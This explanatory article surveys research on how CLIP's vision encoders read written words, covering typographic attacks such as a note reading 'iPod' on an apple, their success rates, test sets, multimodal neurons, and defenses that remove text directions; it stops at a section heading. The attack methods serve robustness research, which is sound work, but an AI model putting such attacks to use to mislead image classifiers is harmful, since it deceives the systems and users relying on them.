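# How CLIP's vision encoders read text in images: the neurons and attention heads involved, and what happens when they are switched off

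## How CLIP represents an image, and how a written word can change the answer

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the text encoder does the same for a piece of text. Training brings a picture's vector close to its caption's vector, so a user can compare any picture with any description. Developers use CLIP to classify and search images, to filter training data, and to encode images for chatbots that accept pictures.

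The image encoder also learned to read. A note with the word "taxi" next to a clock can lead CLIP to label the photograph a taxi. Researchers have traced much of this behavior to small groups of units inside the encoder called attention heads. Their work has produced two claims: that the reading is localized in those heads, and that switching them off prevents such errors with little computation and little harm to CLIP's other abilities.

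### Contrastive training and zero-shot classification

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs. An image encoder produces a vector for each image, and a text encoder produces one for each text. CLIP then maps these vectors linearly into a shared space and rescales them to length one. The cosine similarity of two such vectors is their dot product, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

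A batch of N image-caption pairs yields an N × N grid of similarities, in which N entries belong to true pairs and N² − N to mismatches. The loss treats each row as a multiple-choice question (which of these captions belongs to this picture?) and each column as the reverse. Training raises the similarities of the true pairs and lowers the others. The loss does not specify which aspect of the picture to use for matching. Anything that helps the model pick the right caption out of the 32,768 in a batch lowers the loss, and legible words help a good deal.

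Classification needs no further training, which is why the field calls it zero-shot. The user writes one caption per candidate label, typically "A photo of a {label}.", and the text encoder turns each caption into a vector. CLIP compares these with the image vector, multiplies the similarities by a scale factor, and converts the results into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(label i) = exp(s · cos(x, wᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos(x, wⱼ))

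Here x is the image vector, wᵢ is the vector of caption i, and s is a scale factor learned during training. Radford and colleagues capped s at 100 to keep training stable. Their best model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories, without using any of its 1.28 million labeled training images. The probabilities of the given labels always add up to one, so CLIP picks one of them even if none fits.

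Much of the later research uses OpenCLIP, an open-source reimplementation, with models trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion image-text pairs from the web.

### Inside the image encoder

Most of these image encoders are vision transformers. A B/16 model cuts an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each patch into a vector called a patch token. It adds one more vector, the class token, which starts out the same for every image. After the last layer, a normalization and a linear map turn the class token into CLIP's vector for the whole image. Anything in the image that affects a zero-shot answer therefore has to reach the class token.

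Each layer contains several attention heads and one MLP block (a small feed-forward network). *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes how a head computes its output. The head first computes three short vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. To update the class token, it takes the dot product of the class token's query with each token's key and divides by the square root of the number of entries in the key. A softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to one, which determine how much the head takes from each token. The head's output is the weighted average of the values, which carry the information taken from each token.

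The MLP block processes each token separately. It maps the token to a larger set of units, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and maps the result back to the token's original size. Only attention can therefore move information between tokens. A word on a sticky note occupies a few patches, and it can change the class token only if an attention head copies information from those patches, or from other patches that received it through earlier heads.

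Neither heads nor MLP blocks overwrite a token. Each adds its output to what is there, and this running sum is the residual stream. For the class token, the state after the last layer is

starting vector + sum of all head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs

A B-size encoder has 12 layers of 12 heads, so 144 of these terms come from heads. The sum is exact, but later terms depend on earlier ones, so changing a head in layer 6 also changes the input and output of everything after it.

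Some CLIP models use an older design, the ResNet. CLIP's ResNet slides small filters over the picture instead of cutting it into patches, then uses a single attention step at the end to pool the result into one vector.

### Why captions teach reading

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, suggested that the confusion comes from ordinary pictures, in which the writing on products, signs and labels sits next to the thing it names. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, measured how often captions repeat such writing. They ran a text-recognition model over the 1.99 billion images of LAION-2B and found writing in 54.6% of them. Of all caption words, 15.4% also appear in the picture with the same spelling. The share rises to 30.5% with near matches, which allow for the recognition model's own spelling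 mistakes. Where a picture contains writing, about 61% of captions repeat at least one word of it. (The paper's introduction puts this at over 90%, which its own counts contradict.)

LAION-2B is a biased sample of the web because its makers kept only image-caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored above 0.28, and a model that reads will give high scores to pairs whose caption repeats the writing in the image. Conceptual 12M is a smaller collection whose makers filtered it with fixed rules instead of CLIP. In it, 37% of images contain writing, and 6.2% of caption words exactly repeat that writing. Captions therefore repeat writing even without the CLIP filter, though less often. OpenAI has not released its own 400 million pairs, so nobody outside the company can run the same count on them.

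To test whether repetition in the data teaches CLIP to read, Lin and colleagues trained new models on selected parts of LAION-2B. Models with a B-size vision transformer, trained on 12 million pairs, reached an ImageNet accuracy of 31.4% with randomly selected pictures, 37.0% with pictures without writing and 12.9% with pictures that all contained writing. The models trained only on pictures with writing were the best at reading, measured by how well they matched a word on a blank background to the same word as a caption.

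A further comparison used sets of 3 million pairs in which every picture contained writing. When no caption repeated any of the writing, accuracy was 13.2%, about the same as for a random selection of that size (13.1%). When at least 30% of each caption's words appeared in the picture, accuracy fell to 2.9%. So captions that copy the writing lower accuracy, because they let the model match pairs without learning what objects look like.

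Newer, less direct evidence points the same way. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested 99 CLIP-style models on photographs of objects with a misleading handwritten note. Ten of the models shared the ViT-B/16 architecture but had different training data, and their accuracy at naming the object ranged from 68% to 92%. Two of these ten were trained on data from the same web pool. The model trained on the unfiltered pool scored 88.7%, and the one trained only on the part that passed a CLIP-score filter scored 71.2%. Filtering also shrinks the dataset, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of captions, but the result is consistent with CLIP-based filters favoring pairs in which reading the text in the image helps match it to its caption.

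### Typographic attacks

A typographic attack places a misleading word in an image so that the model reports the word instead of the object. The attacker needs only a pen, with no computation or access to the model. OpenAI researchers first demonstrated the attack in 2021.

Suppose a photograph shows a clock with a note that reads "taxi", and the two labels on offer are "clock" and "taxi". Let the image vector have a cosine similarity of 0.25 to the clock caption and 0.28 to the taxi caption. With a scale factor of 100 these become 25 and 28, and

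p(taxi) = e²⁸ / (e²⁵ + e²⁸) = 1 / (1 + e⁻³) ≈ 0.95

The two captions are at nearly the same angle from the image, 75.5 and 73.7 degrees. The probabilities depend only on the gap between the two similarities, which the scale factor magnifies. A gap of 0.01 gives the higher-scoring caption 73% of the probability, and a gap of 0.02 gives it 88%. If the taxi caption had scored 0.20 before anyone added the note, its probability would have been below 1%. A small shift in the image vector is therefore enough to flip the answer, and a defense has to move the vector only slightly to flip it back.

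Shifts of this size do occur. When Lin and colleagues painted over the writing in LAION images, the average similarity to the unchanged caption fell to 0.297. It was 0.326 when they instead painted over areas of similar shape, taken from the text regions of other images, so removing the words lowered the similarity by about 0.03. In Westerhoff and colleagues' clock-and-taxi photograph, the model gave "taxi" a probability of 87.6%, which at a scale of 100 implies a similarity gap of just under 0.02.

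Across the 99 models tested, the handwritten notes lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 fell from 99.1% to 40.1%, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two labels.

The answer also depends on which labels the user offers. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, took a picture of a cat bearing the word "dog" and added labels that mention the writing, such as an image of a cat with the word "dog" written on it. CLIP then distinguished the animal from the word. In that case the image vector contained information about both, but the plain labels "cat" and "dog" each matched only one of them. Adding such labels works as a defense only if whoever writes them anticipates the attack.

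### The test sets

Studies of attacks report object accuracy, the share of attacked images for which the model names the object, and the text confusion rate, the share for which it names the written word. The two need not add up to 100%, because the model can choose another label. On one set, Liu and colleagues found that a B-size model named the object in 56.3% of images and the word in 30.8%. Clean accuracy, the score on images with no added text, shows how much a defense reduces performance on ordinary images.

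Several of the sets are photographs of everyday objects with a misleading word on a note or tag. Materzyńska and colleagues made the one now called Disentangling. Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, made another to test PAINT, their method of repairing a model by fine-tuning. Later papers also call the photographs PAINT. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, considered both sets too small and built RTA-100. SCAM is the largest and most varied. Nine people took its photographs, and each photograph has one copy with the note blanked out and another with the same word in a digital font.

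The remaining sets start from ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet categories. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, made ImageNet-100-typo by printing a wrong category name at a random spot on each picture, in one of three common fonts. For IN-100-Text, Liu and colleagues instead used an image-editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit, to add the wrong name to the scene in one of seven styles, such as a neon sign, a billboard or a watermark.

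| Set | Images | Objects | Attack words | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disentangling | 180 | 20 | 8 | note in a photograph |
| PAINT | 110 | 89 | 87 | note in a photograph |
| RTA-100 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | handwritten tag in a photograph |
| SCAM | 1,162 | 660 | 206 | handwritten note in a photograph |
| ImageNet-100-typo | 5,000 (test split) | 100 | 100 | printed over the picture |
| IN-100-Text | 5,000 | 100 | 100 | painted into the scene by a model |

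Hufe and colleagues do not state the size of their test split; 5,000 is the number that fits their percentages.

Papers disagree about how many images Disentangling contains. Its makers give 180 images of 20 objects (one of their figure captions says 200), while Azuma and Matsui give 171 images of 19 objects. Both counts come to nine images per object, so the smaller version looks like the original with one object missing. Azuma and Matsui's scores are fractions of 171, so they tested on the smaller version. Liu and colleagues also state 171, but their percentages are possible only with 180. Their PAINT percentages fit 103 photographs, not 110. They also describe RTA-100 as a mixture of real and synthetic images, whereas Azuma and Matsui present it as a real-world set and made their synthetic images separately. None of these discrepancies changes a conclusion by itself, but Disentangling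 and PAINT are so small that one photograph changes a score by between half a percentage point and a full point.

Digital text is a fair substitute for handwriting when testing these attacks, though it fools models slightly more often. For the average CLIP-style model in the SCAM study, the handwritten and digital versions of an attack had the same outcome on about 85% of images. On nearly all the others, only the digital version fooled the model.

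### Linear probes and ablation

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the activations of one layer while the model stays fixed. It computes w · h + b, where h is the activation vector (for instance, the class token after layer 6) and training sets the weights w and the offset b. If the probe correctly classifies the written word, the information is present in that layer's activations in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it.

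Ablation tests whether the model uses a component. The researcher removes the component's output, for example by setting it to zero, and measures what changes. If the text confusion rate drops while clean accuracy holds, the wrong answers depended on that component. This test can overstate a component's role, because zero may be a value that later layers never received in training, or understate it, because other components may make up for the loss.

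## Neurons that respond to a thing and to its written name

Two months after OpenAI announced CLIP, a team at the company published *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), the first account of how CLIP's image encoder handles written words. The team found single neurons that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. They called these neurons multimodal, after a 2005 finding in neuroscience. Researchers recording from electrodes in human brains had found a cell that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name.

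The team found multimodal neurons in every CLIP model it examined, and focused on a mid-sized ResNet called RN50x4. In a ResNet, a neuron is one of the sliding filters, and its activation measures how strongly the filter responds. The neurons discussed here are in the last layer of filters, which comes just before the final attention step and has 2,560 neurons in RN50x4.

### How the team examined single neurons

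The simplest method was to run many images through the model and see which ones activated a neuron most. The team also drew English words as images, fed them in one at a time and recorded which words each neuron responded to. These images contain only letters, so a neuron that responds more strongly to one word than to another must be responding to the writing.

Feature visualization creates an image instead of searching for one. An optimizer changes the pixels step by step to raise the neuron's activation. With a neuron that responds to several kinds of image, this tends to produce an unreadable mixture, so Goh and colleagues steered the optimizer toward one theme at a time, such as faces, logos or text. They collected pictures on the theme and trained a linear probe on the model's lower layers to tell them from ordinary pictures. Then they searched for the image x that maximized

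f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

Here g(x) is the lower-layer activations, f is the computation from those activations to the neuron, and w is the probe's weights. The first term is the neuron's activation, and the second rewards lower-layer activity that is typical of the theme. Multiplying that activity entry by entry (⊙) by the gradient ∇f filters out activity that doesn't affect the neuron.

These methods show a neuron's strongest responses, but its weaker ones can differ. The team therefore sampled images at every level of activation for a few neurons and sorted them by hand without seeing how strongly each image had activated the neuron. Over 90% of the images that activated one neuron most strongly were related to Donald Trump, and associates such as Mike Pence activated it more weakly. A neuron for East Africa responded most strongly to flags and country names, but its medium-strength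 responses, which are far more common, were mostly to people's ethnicity.

In a sample of 50 neurons from the last layer, 76% had a single theme that the team could name (with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 88%). Another 18% were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated themes, and the remaining 6% made no sense to the team. The themes include regions, famous people, emotions, religions, brands, holidays, art styles and colors. Many of these neurons respond to writing as well as to pictures:

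| Neuron | Pictures that activate it | Writing that activates it |
|---|---|---|
| Spider-Man | the costumed hero, spiders, comics | "spider" |
| Finance | piggy banks | "$", "price", "cheap" |
| Waste container | waste containers, necklaces | "trash", "waste", "garbage" |
| Yellow | yellow things | "yellow", "banana", "lemon" |
| Happiness | smiles | "joy" |
| Surprise | shocked faces, even when mostly hidden | "OMG!", "WTF" |

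### Meaning and spelling

The Spider-Man neuron, number 244, responds to photographs of the hero in costume and of real spiders, to drawings and spider-themed icons, and to the word "spider" on its own. By contrast, a person detector in Inception v1, an older image classifier, responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

The finance neuron (number 1330 in OpenAI's announcement of the findings) is a clearer example. It responds to a ceramic pig, a dollar sign and the word "cheap", which share a topic but not a shape, whereas a spider-shaped icon at least looks like a spider. Goh and colleagues compared these neurons to the topic features that language models learn, and suggested that matching pictures with captions leads the image encoder to develop the same kind of feature.

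A handful of neurons in the last layer also respond to particular strings of letters, such as "-ing". Their response weakens roughly with the number of letters one would have to change to get that string. They work across font sizes and on rotated text. The team suspected that they help the model represent words it can't fully read. Some polysemantic neurons also respond to several concepts whose names look alike. One, for example, responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip.

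CLIP's activations for images of whole words reflect both meaning and spelling. The team took the activations for an image of each word and subtracted the average over 10,000 words. The nearest neighbors of "xbox" then included words related by meaning ("Nintendo", "Playstation", "Gaming") and by spelling ("Box", "Lightbox"). The neighbors of "France" included both "Paris" and "Francis". In an early follow-up, *Reading Isn't Believing*, Noever and Noever (2021) wrote "beetle" on a picture of an apple, and CLIP answered "bee". That answer could reflect meaning, because both are insects, or spelling, because "beetle" starts with "bee".

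The model's ability to read a word depends on the script. One neuron responds to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", all in the Latin alphabet. The team found no case in which the model connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning. It did recognize scripts such as Arabic and Japanese, and activated the neurons for the corresponding regions.

### The first typographic attacks

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read and proposed using written words to attack it. The team put wrong labels on household objects and photographed them. When they labeled a Granny Smith apple with a piece of paper that said "iPod", CLIP classified it as an iPod with near certainty.

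The finance neuron responds to both dollar signs and piggy banks, so covering a picture of a dog with dollar signs should make the model label it "piggy bank". This attack worked, even though the words "piggy bank" didn't appear in the image.

To measure how often such attacks work, the team printed a word at eight fixed positions on each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The classifier was a linear probe on RN50x4's activations, which named 74.2% of the pictures correctly before the attack. An attack succeeded if the target class became the top answer, and pictures that the model had already assigned to that class did not count. In one example the model's first choice for a chihuahua was correct, with a probability of 17.5%. With "pizza" written over the dog, "pizza" received 83.7% and "chihuahua" 1.5%. The most successful attack worked on 97% of pictures while changing about 7% of the pixels.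 Results for four of the attacks were:

| Target class | Text added | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| waste container | trash | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| great white shark | shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| piggy bank | $$$ | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The "trash" attack works because the word changes activations that the linear probe uses to recognize waste containers. It can't work by matching the word in the picture to the same word in a label, because the probe learns each class from labeled photographs and never compares the picture with a caption.

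The success rates are high partly because the team chose words that worked well, so an arbitrary word would do worse. The team found "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs by looking for neurons that were sensitive to particular text, and found the others by searching the class names for short, effective ones. The size of the lettering also matters. In Noever and Noever's examples, a small "bike" on a picture of a Model T only lowered CLIP's confidence, while larger lettering of "mountain bike" changed the answer.

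Westerhoff and colleagues tested OpenAI's RN50, a smaller relative of RN50x4, among other models, with handwritten notes. Its accuracy fell from 97.8% to 36.6%, while that of a B/32 vision transformer trained on LAION-2B fell from 98.5% to 74.7%.

### Color words in the wrong color

Goh and colleagues likened the attacks to the Stroop effect. When the word "green" appears in red, people take longer to name the color of the letters and make more mistakes. CLIP can't slow down as people do, and the team reported that it had a very high error rate when classifying such images by color.

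Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, repeated the test on a large scale. With words on a white background, CLIP chose the color of the letters in 16.7% of cases and the color that the word names in 81.1%. They also made 495,000 images in which the word, the letters and the background each stood for a different color, and tried five captions on such images. The blank in each caption marks the place of the color name:

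| Caption | Answer: written word | Answer: color of letters | Answer: color of background |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text says ___ | 85.2% | 0.8% | 14.0% |
| ___ (color name alone) | 77.1% | 1.1% | 21.8% |
| My favorite word, written in the color ___ | 61.0% | 2.0% | 37.0% |
| The color of the background is ___ | 59.6% | 1.7% | 38.6% |
| The word is written in ___ font | 59.5% | 2.4% | 38.0% |

Changing the wording of the caption shifts the results by up to 26 percentage points. But captions about the letters and captions about the background produced nearly the same answers, and no caption got CLIP to name the color of the letters more than 2.4% of the time. CLIP can identify colors in other images. When Arias and colleagues showed it plain shapes without text, the caption about the background yielded the right answer in 81% of cases, as long as neither the shape nor the background was black,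 white or gray.

*Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) measured the same preference without any sentence around the color name. The image vector lay closer to the written color than to the ink color in 87 of 90 images where the two conflicted.

### The prompt objection

Soon after the photograph of the apple appeared, critics objected that CLIP had made no real mistake, because "apple" and "iPod" each fit part of the picture. Such errors become much rarer with a caption that describes an apple with a note reading "iPod". Cheng and colleagues later found the same effect in their experiment with the cat and the word "dog".

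The writing can also help CLIP classify an image correctly. In the 2021 blog post *Pixels still beat text*, Stanislav Fort pasted handwritten stickers with the correct class name onto images from CIFAR-10, a benchmark with ten categories, and CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%.

The objection is right that the image vector still contains information about the apple. Azuma and Matsui's Defense-Prefix, a learned token placed before the class name in every caption, improves accuracy on attacked images without changing the image encoder, so the information about the object must have survived the attack.

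It is less clear that CLIP keeps track of which thing is real and which is written. A caption that mentions both an apple and an iPod could score well because each word matches something in the picture. Ruling this out requires showing that the caption scores higher than its reverse, an iPod with a note that reads "apple". The color tests are another reason for doubt, since captions worded explicitly to retrieve the color of the letters almost never do. The objection also doesn't explain the results with linear probes. Those probes still had to pick one of 1,000 classes, but they used no captions, so better wording could not have helped them.

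### How neurons in a vision transformer affect the output

Most later research is on vision transformers, whose neurons are in the MLP blocks. A B-size encoder has 3,072 of these neurons in each layer. Their output at the patches showing a sticky note can reach the class token only through attention heads in later layers.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, built their method on this route. Two simpler measurements had told them little. A neuron's direct effect, which is what it adds to the class token itself, is negligible. Replacing a neuron's activation with its average and rerunning the model also reveals little, because many neurons encode the same concept. So they calculated how much of a neuron's output reaches the image vector through later attention heads. They called this its second-order effect. Leaving out normalization,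 which their calculations do include, it is

φ(I) = Σₕ Σᵢ pᵢ(I) · aₕᵢ(I) · (P Wₕ w)

The sums run over every head h in the later layers and every token i. Here pᵢ(I) is the neuron's activation at token i of image I, and aₕᵢ(I) is the share of the class token's attention that goes to token i in head h. The bracket contains only fixed weights. In it, w is the vector that the neuron adds to a token per unit of activation, Wₕ is the matrix that head h applies to what it copies, and P is the final linear map to CLIP's shared space.

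Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 at a patch of the sticky note. If a later head gives that patch 30% of its attention, it adds 0.6 times the vector P Wₕ w to the image vector, but if it gives the patch 1%, it adds only 0.02 times that vector. A strongly active neuron can therefore have almost no second-order effect if no later head attends much to the patches where the neuron is active.

In OpenAI's B/32 model, these effects matter most for neurons in layers 8 to 10, just before the heads that contribute most to the output. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the effects of all neurons in layer 9 with their averages, and ImageNet accuracy fell to 29.6%. When they instead replaced the activations themselves and let the rest of the model respond, accuracy fell only to 52.3%, because other components compensated. Each neuron's effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images.

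The heads' fixed vectors can point in different directions, so a neuron's effect could in principle point somewhere new for every image. In practice one direction per neuron comes close:

φ(I) ≈ x(I) · r + b

Here r is the direction along which the neuron's largest effects vary most, x(I) is a number that depends on the image, and b is the average effect. Using this approximation for all neurons of a layer barely changed ImageNet accuracy, even though r accounts for only 48.2% of the variation in the effects in layer 9. Some of the variation it leaves out could well concern writing, since accuracy on ordinary photographs is a poor measure of reading.

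### Describing neurons with words

The direction r lies in the space that images and captions share, so vectors from the text encoder can describe it. Gandelsman and colleagues started from a large pool of texts, such as the 30,000 most common English words, and used a standard algorithm to approximate r as a weighted sum of a few of them:

r ≈ γ₁t₁ + γ₂t₂ + … + γₘtₘ

Each t is the vector of a text, and each γ is that text's weight. For one neuron, the leading words were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the neuron had its largest effect on images of cars and boats. For another, they were "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent". These neurons are more complex than their leading words suggest, since the approximation needed 128 texts per neuron to come close to the model's original accuracy.

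If a neuron responds to both cars and boats, the wrong one can activate it. To test this, the team generated misleading images. For a pair of classes such as dog and deer, they selected the 100 neurons whose directions best separated the two captions and collected the words that these neurons linked to "deer". A language model then wrote scene descriptions that included a dog and many of those words but no deer, and an image generator drew them. The team removed pictures that showed a deer or lacked a dog.

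CLIP misclassified an average of 22.7 out of 100 dog pictures as deer. When the team chose words by their similarity to the class names instead of through the neurons, the figure was 3.3. For the four other pairs of classes, the neuron-based method produced 5.3 to 8.0 such errors per 100 pictures. It caused more errors on average than every alternative, but for some pairs the difference was small compared with the variation between the three runs. The neurons' word lists therefore reflect real confusions in the model, though mostly weak ones.

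These lists show what a neuron contributes to the image vector, not what activates it. A neuron with "yacht" on its list may respond to photographs of yachts, to the written word, or to both. Goh and colleagues could tell these cases apart because they tested their neurons on pictures of words, which Gandelsman and colleagues did not do.

### Where the reading happens

Even a neuron shown to respond to both a thing and its written name reveals little about how the model reads. Before the word "spider" activates the Spider-Man neuron, earlier layers have turned strokes into letters and letters into something specific to that word. The neuron receives both this information and information from pictures of spiders. Goh and colleagues did intervene on some neurons, but only to test their effect on the output. When they raised the activation of an emotion neuron on a blank image, the score of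 the matching emotion word went up. This confirms the neuron's effect but doesn't show which components supply it with information about the word.

They also wrote that typographic attacks work only on models with multimodal neurons. This is plausible, but they did not switch the neurons off to see whether the attacks stopped. Switching them off would be a poor defense anyway, because without the Spider-Man neuron, CLIP would probably lose part of its response to real spiders as well as to the word. Blocking only the word requires intervening before the network combines the signals from the word and the spider.

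Arias and colleagues classified the neurons in every layer of a ResNet-style CLIP encoder, including the early ones. They recorded which images activated each neuron most and what share of that activation came from images containing a given color, whether as a written word, the color of the letters or the color of the background. Neurons for one particular color word became more common in deeper layers. Neurons that responded to both a color and its written name appeared in earlier layers than the multimodal neurons of previous studies, so the encoder does not combine words and pictures at a single layer. Like most of the evidence from neurons, these results show what activates the neurons, but the study did not test what happens when they are switched off.

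Multimodal neurons may not dominate the encoder as a whole. *Language-biased image classification* (2022) compared how CLIP represents pictures and the words printed over them, and found no shared representation. The printed words disturbed classification whether or not their meaning was close to the picture's. This finding is compatible with the existence of multimodal neurons if they carry only part of what the encoder represents. Some information has no neuron of its own. For example, CLIP often recognizes photographs of San Francisco, but OpenAI's researchers found no San Francisco neuron and suspected that a direction across many neurons encodes the city.

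In vision transformers, the formula for second-order effects treats attention weights as fixed, so it omits a route that could be important for reading. Neurons also influence the queries and keys from which later heads compute those weights. A neuron that marks a patch as containing writing could make a later head attend to that patch, and the formula would not count this. Research on the heads themselves suggests that reading and object recognition are more clearly separated in heads than in multimodal neurons. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), units in some heads respond to pictures that have nothing in common except writing, while units in other heads each respond to a single kind of object, such as mallards or film cameras.

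## Directions and learned features that separate writing from objects

A neural network can store information along a direction that combines many neurons. OpenAI's researchers suspected that CLIP does this for San Francisco. Several groups have therefore searched CLIP's activations for directions that represent written words, and removed those directions to test whether CLIP can still recognize objects. Their methods do not require knowing which heads or MLP blocks produced the information.

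### Reading words that don't exist

Materzyńska and colleagues first tested how closely CLIP's image encoder ties a written word to its meaning. They replaced each class caption with a picture of the class name, so that the image encoder processed the names as well as the photographs. CLIP's B/32 model matched 10.6% of ImageNet photographs to the picture of the right class name, compared with 56.7% using ordinary captions and 0.1% by chance. The image encoder therefore links photographs to pictures of their names, but much more weakly than CLIP links photographs to their captions.

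They also gave CLIP pictures of 20,000 English words and 20,000 random strings of three to eight letters. CLIP picked the matching text out of 20,000 candidates for 76.4% of the real words and 61.8% of the random strings. It had probably never seen most of the random strings, so its representation of spelling must be partly independent of meaning.

### The learned projection

If spelling has its own directions, a suitable matrix could remove them. Materzyńska and colleagues trained a matrix W that multiplies both the image vector x and the caption vector t, so that CLIP compares Wx with Wt. In B/32, W turns these 512-entry vectors into vectors with k entries. A penalty on ‖I − WWᵀ‖ pushes the rows of W to have length one and be perpendicular to each other, so that W keeps k perpendicular directions of the space and discards the rest. With k = 512, W would only rotate the space, which leaves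 every cosine similarity unchanged.

Each training example contained an ImageNet photograph, its class caption, a string of letters, a picture of that string, and a copy of the photograph with the string printed on it. Half of the strings were English words and half were nonsense. From these items the team formed six kinds of pairs, three that match by object and three that match by writing, and computed CLIP's usual contrastive loss on each. The "forget to spell" version of W minimizes

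L = (losses on object pairs) − (losses on writing pairs) + γ‖I − WWᵀ‖

with γ = 0.5. Subtracting a loss rewards W for making that match fail. The "learn to spell" version swaps the first two signs. Using all six pairs did not give the best results, so the final versions each kept the three pairs they were meant to match and only one of the others.

The best size was 64 dimensions for "learn to spell" and 256 for "forget to spell". On held-out examples with real words, the share of correct matches was:

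| Match | Original CLIP | Learn to spell | Forget to spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| photograph to class caption | 56.7% | 0.2% | 50.4% |
| photograph with a string on it to class caption | 33.0% | 0.1% | 40.6% |
| photograph with a word on it to the same photograph without it | 90.0% | 1.2% | 97.8% |
| picture of a word to the word as text | 76.3% | 91.9% | 1.4% |
| photograph with a word on it to a picture of the word | 98.9% | 99.6% | 9.1% |
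| photograph with a word on it to the word as text | 62.6% | 90.3% | 0.2% |

The 64 directions work better than the full vector for reading text but are almost useless for recognizing objects. The 256 directions show the reverse pattern, but separate the two abilities less cleanly. With these directions, printing a string on the photographs still lowers accuracy by about 10 points, compared with 24 points in the original model, and accuracy on unaltered photographs falls by about 6 points.

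Without the penalty on W, the "forget to spell" version classified only 12.9% of unaltered photographs correctly. The penalty applies to each matrix separately, and training doesn't require the 64 reading directions to be perpendicular to the 256 object directions. The two projections therefore don't divide the space neatly into a part for writing and a part for objects.

### Tests on generated images and real photographs

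Materzyńska and colleagues also used the projections to steer an image generator, VQGAN. An optimizer adjusts the generator's input to make CLIP's vector for the image as similar as possible to its vector for a text prompt. With the original CLIP, such images often spell out the prompt. The team generated images for 1,000 real words and 1,000 nonsense strings, then ran a text-recognition program on them. They counted a detection if the writing covered more than 10% of the image and shared at least two letters with the prompt.

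The detection rate with "learn to spell" was 25 percentage points higher than with the original CLIP and 55 points higher than with "forget to spell". For nonsense prompts, the images made with "forget to spell" still contained marks that looked like text, though they resembled Asian scripts more than Latin letters.

Both projections also worked on photographs, although they were trained only on digitally printed strings. The 64-dimensional "learn to spell" projection identified 64.6% of words in cropped photographs from 1,000 candidates, close to the full vector's 69.4%. The "forget to spell" projection raised object accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2% on the team's own Disentangling photographs.

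Azuma and Matsui later tested the published projection more widely. It lowered average accuracy on ten ordinary image datasets from 61.6% to 49.5%, and accuracy at telling car models apart from 58.7% to 40.3%. A likely reason is that W was trained to preserve information using only ImageNet, where many of the distinctions between car models don't matter. When they printed wrong labels on these images, the projection raised average accuracy only from 34.6% to 37.4%.

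### The same idea in larger models

The cost of removing text directions also varies between models. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, studied five vision-language models, in which a language model answers questions about an image. They painted over the writing in 315 photographs and recorded how this changed the activations inside the language model. Principal component analysis then gave them the perpendicular directions along which these changes varied most. To remove the top N directions p₁ to p_N from an activation h, they computed

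h′ = h − Σᵢ (h · pᵢ) pᵢ

In layer 17 of Qwen3-VL-4B, a single direction accounted for 72.9% of the variation. Removing the leading directions lowered the model's accuracy at reading text in photographs by as much as 69.6 points. One version of the intervention, which removed five directions across layers 17 to 19, lowered accuracy on a spatial reasoning test only slightly, from 81.5% to 79.5%, and raised accuracy at counting objects from 91.4% to 95.7%. But in InternVL3.5-4B, removing just one direction in layer 2 lowered spatial reasoning from 69.2% to 25.0% and counting from 78.9% to 69.2%. Removing a few directions can therefore be enough to block reading, but in some models it also harms other abilities.

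### How a sparse dictionary works

Materzyńska and colleagues had to decide in advance what to separate. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a long list of directions, called features, from activations alone, and researchers work out afterwards what each one responds to. It has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from the active features:

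f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x = Σⱼ fⱼ(x) nⱼ + b + ε(x)

Here x is the activation (for example, the class token after the last layer), fⱼ(x) is the activity of feature j, and nⱼ is the direction of that feature. The function σ sets negative values to zero, b is a constant vector, and ε(x) is the part of x that the dictionary does not reproduce.

Training minimizes the squared length of ε(x). There are far more features than entries in x, so many combinations of features could rebuild the same activation. Sparsity favors combinations with few active features. Some autoencoders add a penalty on the sum of all feature activities, while others keep only the k most active features and set the rest to zero. A picture of a mug with a printed label might then activate one feature for mugs, another for printed text and a few dozen more, with all others at zero. Features may not separate this clearly,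 but they are often easier to interpret than neurons.

### Suppressing text features

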